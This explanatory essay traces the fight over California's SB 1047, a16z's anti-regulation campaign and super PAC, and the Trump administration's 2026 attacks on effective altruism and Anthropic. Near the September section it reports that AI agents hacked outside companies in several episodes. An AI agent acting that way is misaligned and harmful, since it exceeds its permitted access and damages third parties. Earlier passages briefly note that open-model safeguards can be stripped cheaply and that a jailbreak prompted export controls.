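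Midha compared the bill's approach to liability to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver had modified. Wiener answered that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, while only the attorney general could sue under his bill. The firm replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit negligence suits, and that existing law did not let the state order a company to delete a model.

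The firm's strongest argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. The Assembly committee supported the bill but conceded much of this argument in its analysis. Under the bill, the original developer would remain responsible for a model's safety until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it. Yet a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee wrote of the developer's task, "It is not clear that this is possible." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly criticised the bill's opponents, but noted that people could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Supporters could reply that a company should not publish a model capable of mass killing if its safeguards are so easy to remove. The two sides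 disagreed about whether such models were coming, and about who should bear the burden of caution until they knew.

Casado wanted to regulate "marginal risk", the dangers that AI adds to those of existing software. He told Krishnan that "there isn't a shred of evidence" linking a model's safety to the computing power used to train it, and that a small model trained on classified data might be worse than a huge general one. He preferred rules for particular uses, such as deepfakes and child abuse images. He also expected AI progress to level off, as he said computer systems always do, but it has not. That December he repeated the marginal-risk argument in an opinion piece, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024). By then he mentioned the doomers only in passing, as "well-funded organizations concerned with existential risk", one of several groups he accused of shouting.

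### Could founders go to jail?

The June text required a developer to certify that it was complying with the law, first within 30 days of releasing a model and then every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

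The startup incubator Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The introduction to Midha's interview was more precise, saying that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury, which is true if the developer does so knowingly. Midha himself was less precise, saying that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field.

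Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a knowing lie. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform. A16z replied that the certificate called for judgments about vague risks, so an officer who left out a remote disaster might face prosecution. Lawyers would therefore tell startups to list every conceivable harm, making the certificates useless.

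The point about useless certificates is a sensible criticism of many disclosure rules. But the firm also acknowledged in its letter that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, and a developer who fails to foresee a misuse lacks that knowledge. Brookings likewise judged the jail claim a misrepresentation and added that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury, although some people had warned that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. The bill's drafters could have done more to reassure developers. An earlier draft had expressly forgiven some good-faith errors, but the committee removed that protection in June along with the exemption that contained it.

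According to Tech Policy Press, amendments in mid-August replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, so the bill the legislature sent to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of the month did not include jail time for a false certificate.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called the bill well-intentioned but objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was close to Casado's argument about size, but Newsom didn't necessarily get it from a16z, because the bill had many other prominent critics, including the Stanford AI scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign, describes how Pelosi cited false claims by Li and several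 members of Congress, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. O'Farrell (2026) writes in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* that the group has raised more than $125 million, and traces its methods to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC to which a16z had contributed heavily.

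The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, described their opponents in Fortune (2025) as "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". This is the same accusation as "decel", but it doesn't mention EA. A news report quoted by the link blog skybrian did make that connection. It placed the launch in a rift between "doomers" and "AI boomers", and said many of the pessimists had ties to effective altruism. By May 2026 the group was endorsing Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had backed three who all said AI needed regulation, and that Vlasto spoke of "putting the politics and extremes aside". The group said it wanted a single federal policy to replace a patchwork of state laws.

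The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer who had co-sponsored state AI regulation and was running for Congress in Manhattan. O'Farrell notes that the ads against him barely mentioned AI. One in January claimed he had made his money developing technology for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, which Bores said was false. He had worked at Palantir, a data company whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale donated to the super PAC. An attack over ICE was more likely to sway Democratic primary voters than one over effective altruism.

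Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) had Lasher ahead by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Bores said in his concession speech that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to make him an example. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, but super PACs that favour strict AI rules had spent more than $18 million on ads for him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry's money. Lasher had also co-sponsored AI regulation, and Nadler, the retiring congressman, had chosen him as his successor.

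About $12 million of the money for Bores came from Public First Action, a network that campaigns for AI safety. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the network $20 million. A16z's old charge fits better here than it did in California, since an AI company was paying to elect politicians who would write rules for its own industry. The safety side had also spent more nationally by late June, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). The magazine concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June.

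O'Farrell objected to both sides' spending. He had been a16z's first outside general partner and, according to the note accompanying his essay, resigned in May 2025 but kept investments. He accepted that bad regulation could cripple a useful technology, but thought the super PAC his former partners had helped found was meant to scare off politicians who were too interested in regulating AI. He proposed using the money to teach politicians about AI and pay for policy research, including work on safety. His essay links to the Center for AI Safety.

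## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, although the movement hardly came up in Leading the Future's campaign. By September 2026, officials were describing fear of AI as the product of a fringe ideology. David Sacks had made a similar claim ten months earlier.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks, who had criticised OpenAI's nonprofit structure during the board crisis, became Trump's AI and crypto czar in 2025. That November he wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires, and said their "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. Earlier that year, From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*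 had made a cruder version of this argument, blaming the influence of Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz for British and European pressure on American AI companies.

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. She lists hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source, and concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

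In its reply to Fortune, Open Philanthropy defended its work and did not dispute the sums. But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers all efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research rather than publicity, including research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the amount spent on persuading the public must be smaller than Sacks implied.

He also had to show that the money changed people's minds, and he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University published in its 2025 *AI Index*, but the survey's other results do not support his argument. Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as wary as Americans. American optimism had also risen by four points since 2022, when one would expect a fall if doomer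 money had turned Americans against AI. Chinese respondents also live under a government that promotes AI and censors its critics.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. That was a good answer in 2025 but is less complete now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By then, Americans had heard similar warnings from the heads of the largest AI companies, so hidden donors are not needed to explain the result, although Sacks could take it as proof that the propaganda worked.

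### The dispute with Anthropic

The next official attack on EA arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a post on X accusing the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to strong-arm the military. Peacock (2026) copied the post to a forum for effective altruists in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. In a longer excerpt, *Department of War*, Hegseth also calls Anthropic's philosophy "defective altruism".

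The government had previously reserved the "supply chain risk" label for companies such as Huawei, according to an article on the media page of the Economic Security Project, whose Californian affiliate had sponsored SB 1047. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The quarrel had little to do with the risk of human extinction. A supplier with no connection to EA could have asked for the same limits, and Hegseth would presumably have criticized it in other terms.

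That spring the administration was itself becoming more cautious about AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House planned to put the most capable models through safety evaluations and that accelerationists were losing influence. Sacks had left his post as czar for a seat on the president's science and technology council. An executive order on advanced AI followed. In Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), Mike Masnick called the order effectively the same plan as Biden's, but more confusing.

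On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the legal site Lawfare, say the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone, three days after launching them. The government lifted its controls on Fable around the start of July (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*).

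The administration took at least one danger of AI, hacking, seriously enough to treat two commercial models like weapons. The order makes it harder to say that only a fringe philosophy could lead anyone to restrict a model, though someone can fear hackers and still dismiss the idea of an AI takeover, as Andreessen did in his June 2023 essay.

### September 2026

The September campaign was a response to AI executives' calls for slower AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in making these calls after AI agents hacked outside companies in several episodes. Trump rejected the idea. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that on 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared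 fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

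Fewer officials were involved than Forlini's word "chorus" suggests. Hegseth's remarks in the article come from his February post about the contract. Michael is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, so the slogan and the Fox interview came from the same office. Sacks was by then an outside adviser. Trump attacked doomers and the idea of an AI takeover, but he did not mention EA in the remarks that Scribner quotes.

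The label was also a poor fit for the people calling for a slowdown. Altman, whom two directors with EA ties had helped to fire three years earlier, was now asking for something that EA's enemies call "decel". Dismissing a philosophy that few voters have heard of is easier than explaining why the heads of rival AI companies wanted to go slower when they stood to make fortunes from going faster. They might have had selfish reasons, since a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. That criticism, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument, would at least have addressed the executives who were calling for a slowdown.

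Amodei became the main target. For *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo said EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds without directly tying Amodei to any of them. It named him and his sister Daniela among the people who built the EA network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot".

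Some of those connections are real. *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, according to Scribner. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela. But Amodei did not found the movement, which Forlini traces to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in 2009. And because the 2017 grant went to OpenAI, which Altman now runs, a memo about who promoted fears of AI doom could have cited that company's ties as well.

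By October the campaign had widened beyond effective altruists. In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. The article appeared in a right-wing magazine, and presumably few of its readers were effective altruists.

### Links to Andreessen Horowitz

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes a July 2024 podcast on which Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump and described their access to him. Ten days earlier, they had spent three hours at dinner with him at his New Jersey golf club. Horowitz said Ivanka Trump and her children had just visited his house. The two men read out the campaign's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump.

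Masnick goes further and says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the exchange he quotes shows only two investors discussing a written promise with a candidate who agreed with it. The quoted passages do not mention EA, although Horowitz did mock the idea of regulating AI now because someone might one day build "a sentient model".

Sriram Krishnan is the most direct link. As an a16z partner, he hosted Casado's discussion of SB 1047 and described the bill as part of a fight between EA and optimism. In December 2024, Trump chose him as a White House adviser on AI policy, to work with Sacks. So Sacks, who made the 2025 accusation, was working with someone who already saw the debate in the firm's terms. This does not show that Krishnan was involved in the accusation, and Scribner does not mention him among the people attacking EA in September.

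Sacks was also friendly with the firm. He discussed AI policy with its founders on the a16z podcast in 2025. The firm reran the episode on 16 July 2026 as *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) and called it one of the year's most discussed conversations. A summary lists export controls, open-source AI, energy and the race with China among the topics, but not EA.

The evidence linking the campaign to the firm is mostly shared vocabulary, and there is plenty of it. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and Sacks complained of propaganda money. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge that would fit in the Baptists and bootleggers passage. Andreessen's manifesto has a section called "The Enemy", and Trump used the same words in capitals.

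This is suggestive, but "doomer" was common slang online, "regulatory capture" is a textbook term, and politicians often use the word "enemy". Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt for his evidence, and Hegseth had his own contract dispute. In his essays, Andreessen attacks the safety movement for holding back growth, not for being un-American, and he makes no complaints like the memo's about shrimp and foreigners. Influence through Krishnan or Sacks is plausible but remains an inference.

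Andreessen's argument in the spring of 2026 was also milder than the officials' later ones. He said that doomers and utopians both expected change to come too fast, which was a forecast rather than an accusation. Scribner quotes neither him nor Casado among the critics of EA.

### The silence about the June controls

Masnick accused the investors of inconsistency over the Commerce Department's June order. In his first article, he wrote that venture capitalists who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful AI models were now cheering while Trump did it, or were "conspicuously quiet". Two weeks later, he criticized Andreessen and Horowitz by name, arguing that they had wanted access all along. He pointed to how much of the 2024 podcast they spent complaining that Biden and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would not meet them.

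On that podcast, Horowitz had compared precautionary AI rules to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Trump's officials took two models away from their users in one evening, which Biden's order never did. The firm might have been expected to object, since in 2024 it had worried about a California law that would let the state have a model deleted.

Andreessen and Horowitz do not appear to have answered the charge. Horowitz's 2024 remarks contain the start of an answer, because he also said that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". A hole in the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking might qualify. He also recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China, and an order aimed at foreign users fits that view. These arguments would justify some action, but not necessarily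 action without a hearing or warning.

Other opponents of AI regulation did speak up. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who work at think tanks that favour light regulation. They argued that even readers who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy should object to the "escalation of government intervention". Their criticism weakens Masnick's charge against the whole anti-regulation camp, but it also makes the investors' silence look more like a choice. Several companies in a16z's portfolio, including Mistral, compete with Anthropic, which gives the firm a commercial reason to keep quiet, though silence is poor evidence of motive.

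### Other explanations for the backlash

EA is an easy target for its Republican opponents. The movement had celebrated Bankman-Fried, who turned out to be a fraud. Its donors paid for AI advisers in Congress, and its members debate the welfare of shrimp. A 2024 survey of effective altruists, cited by Forlini, found that 70% leaned left, 75% were white and 68.8% were male, with an average age of 32.

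Republicans aren't the only ones who dislike EA. "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous," a Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo, though the donor was a tech entrepreneur with money in an AI company.

EA's reputation made it easy to attack, but doesn't explain the timing of the attacks. FTX collapsed in 2022, three years before Sacks made his accusation. Hegseth's attack came in February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the meme campaign came in September, when Amodei and other executives were asking for a slowdown. The timing of the 2026 attacks suggests the administration's disputes with AI companies mattered more than anything the wider movement had done. Officials don't seem to have objected to EA charities buying malaria nets during this period.

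Partisan politics helps explain why Amodei took most of the blame for a call that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also made. The article on the Economic Security Project's site describes him as a rare AI chief executive who declined to back Trump. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One senior official said Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. The sources also said the White House thought Anthropic had hired too many Biden-era liberals.

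Financial interests well beyond a16z also matter. Forlini says the administration feared that any AI slowdown would help China and hurt a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. Those worries would give Trump reason to resist a slowdown even without Andreessen's essays. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, was present for Trump's hoax remarks.

Some of EA's harshest critics want the opposite of what a16z wants. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former believer in longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority), has long called the movement cult-like, a charge that investors also make but for incompatible reasons. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group EA with transhumanism and other utopian ideas about technology, and Torres thinks the accelerationists closely resemble the people they mock. On this view, both camps are too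 fond of the idea of building a superintelligence, and the world would be better off if nobody tried.

### Effects on the groups under attack

Anthropic has distanced itself somewhat from EA. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's models, said EA was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member. These statements somewhat understate the company's many old ties to the movement. But the *Wired* interviews came before Hegseth's post and the September campaign, so those attacks cannot have caused them, and FTX's collapse had already given any company a reason to avoid the name.

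Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, about a week after Sacks's accusation. The foundation said it wanted a name that reflected its growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, since a coefficient multiplies what it is next to. A large foundation is unlikely to choose a new name in a week, so the accusation probably didn't prompt the change. The foundation may well have been glad to drop the old name, but the timing alone can't show that.

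The campaign did clearer harm to Anthropic, which lost its federal customers in February and its best products for a few weeks in June. By September it was also preparing for a stock market listing that Curi and Caputo expected to set a record, and they thought a hostile White House would worry investors. The safety groups faced a political danger. Members of both parties had begun to take up AI safety, and Forlini reports fears that making it a test of loyalty to Trump would divide them. Forlini also writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, although one September poll cannot show whether the campaign contributed.
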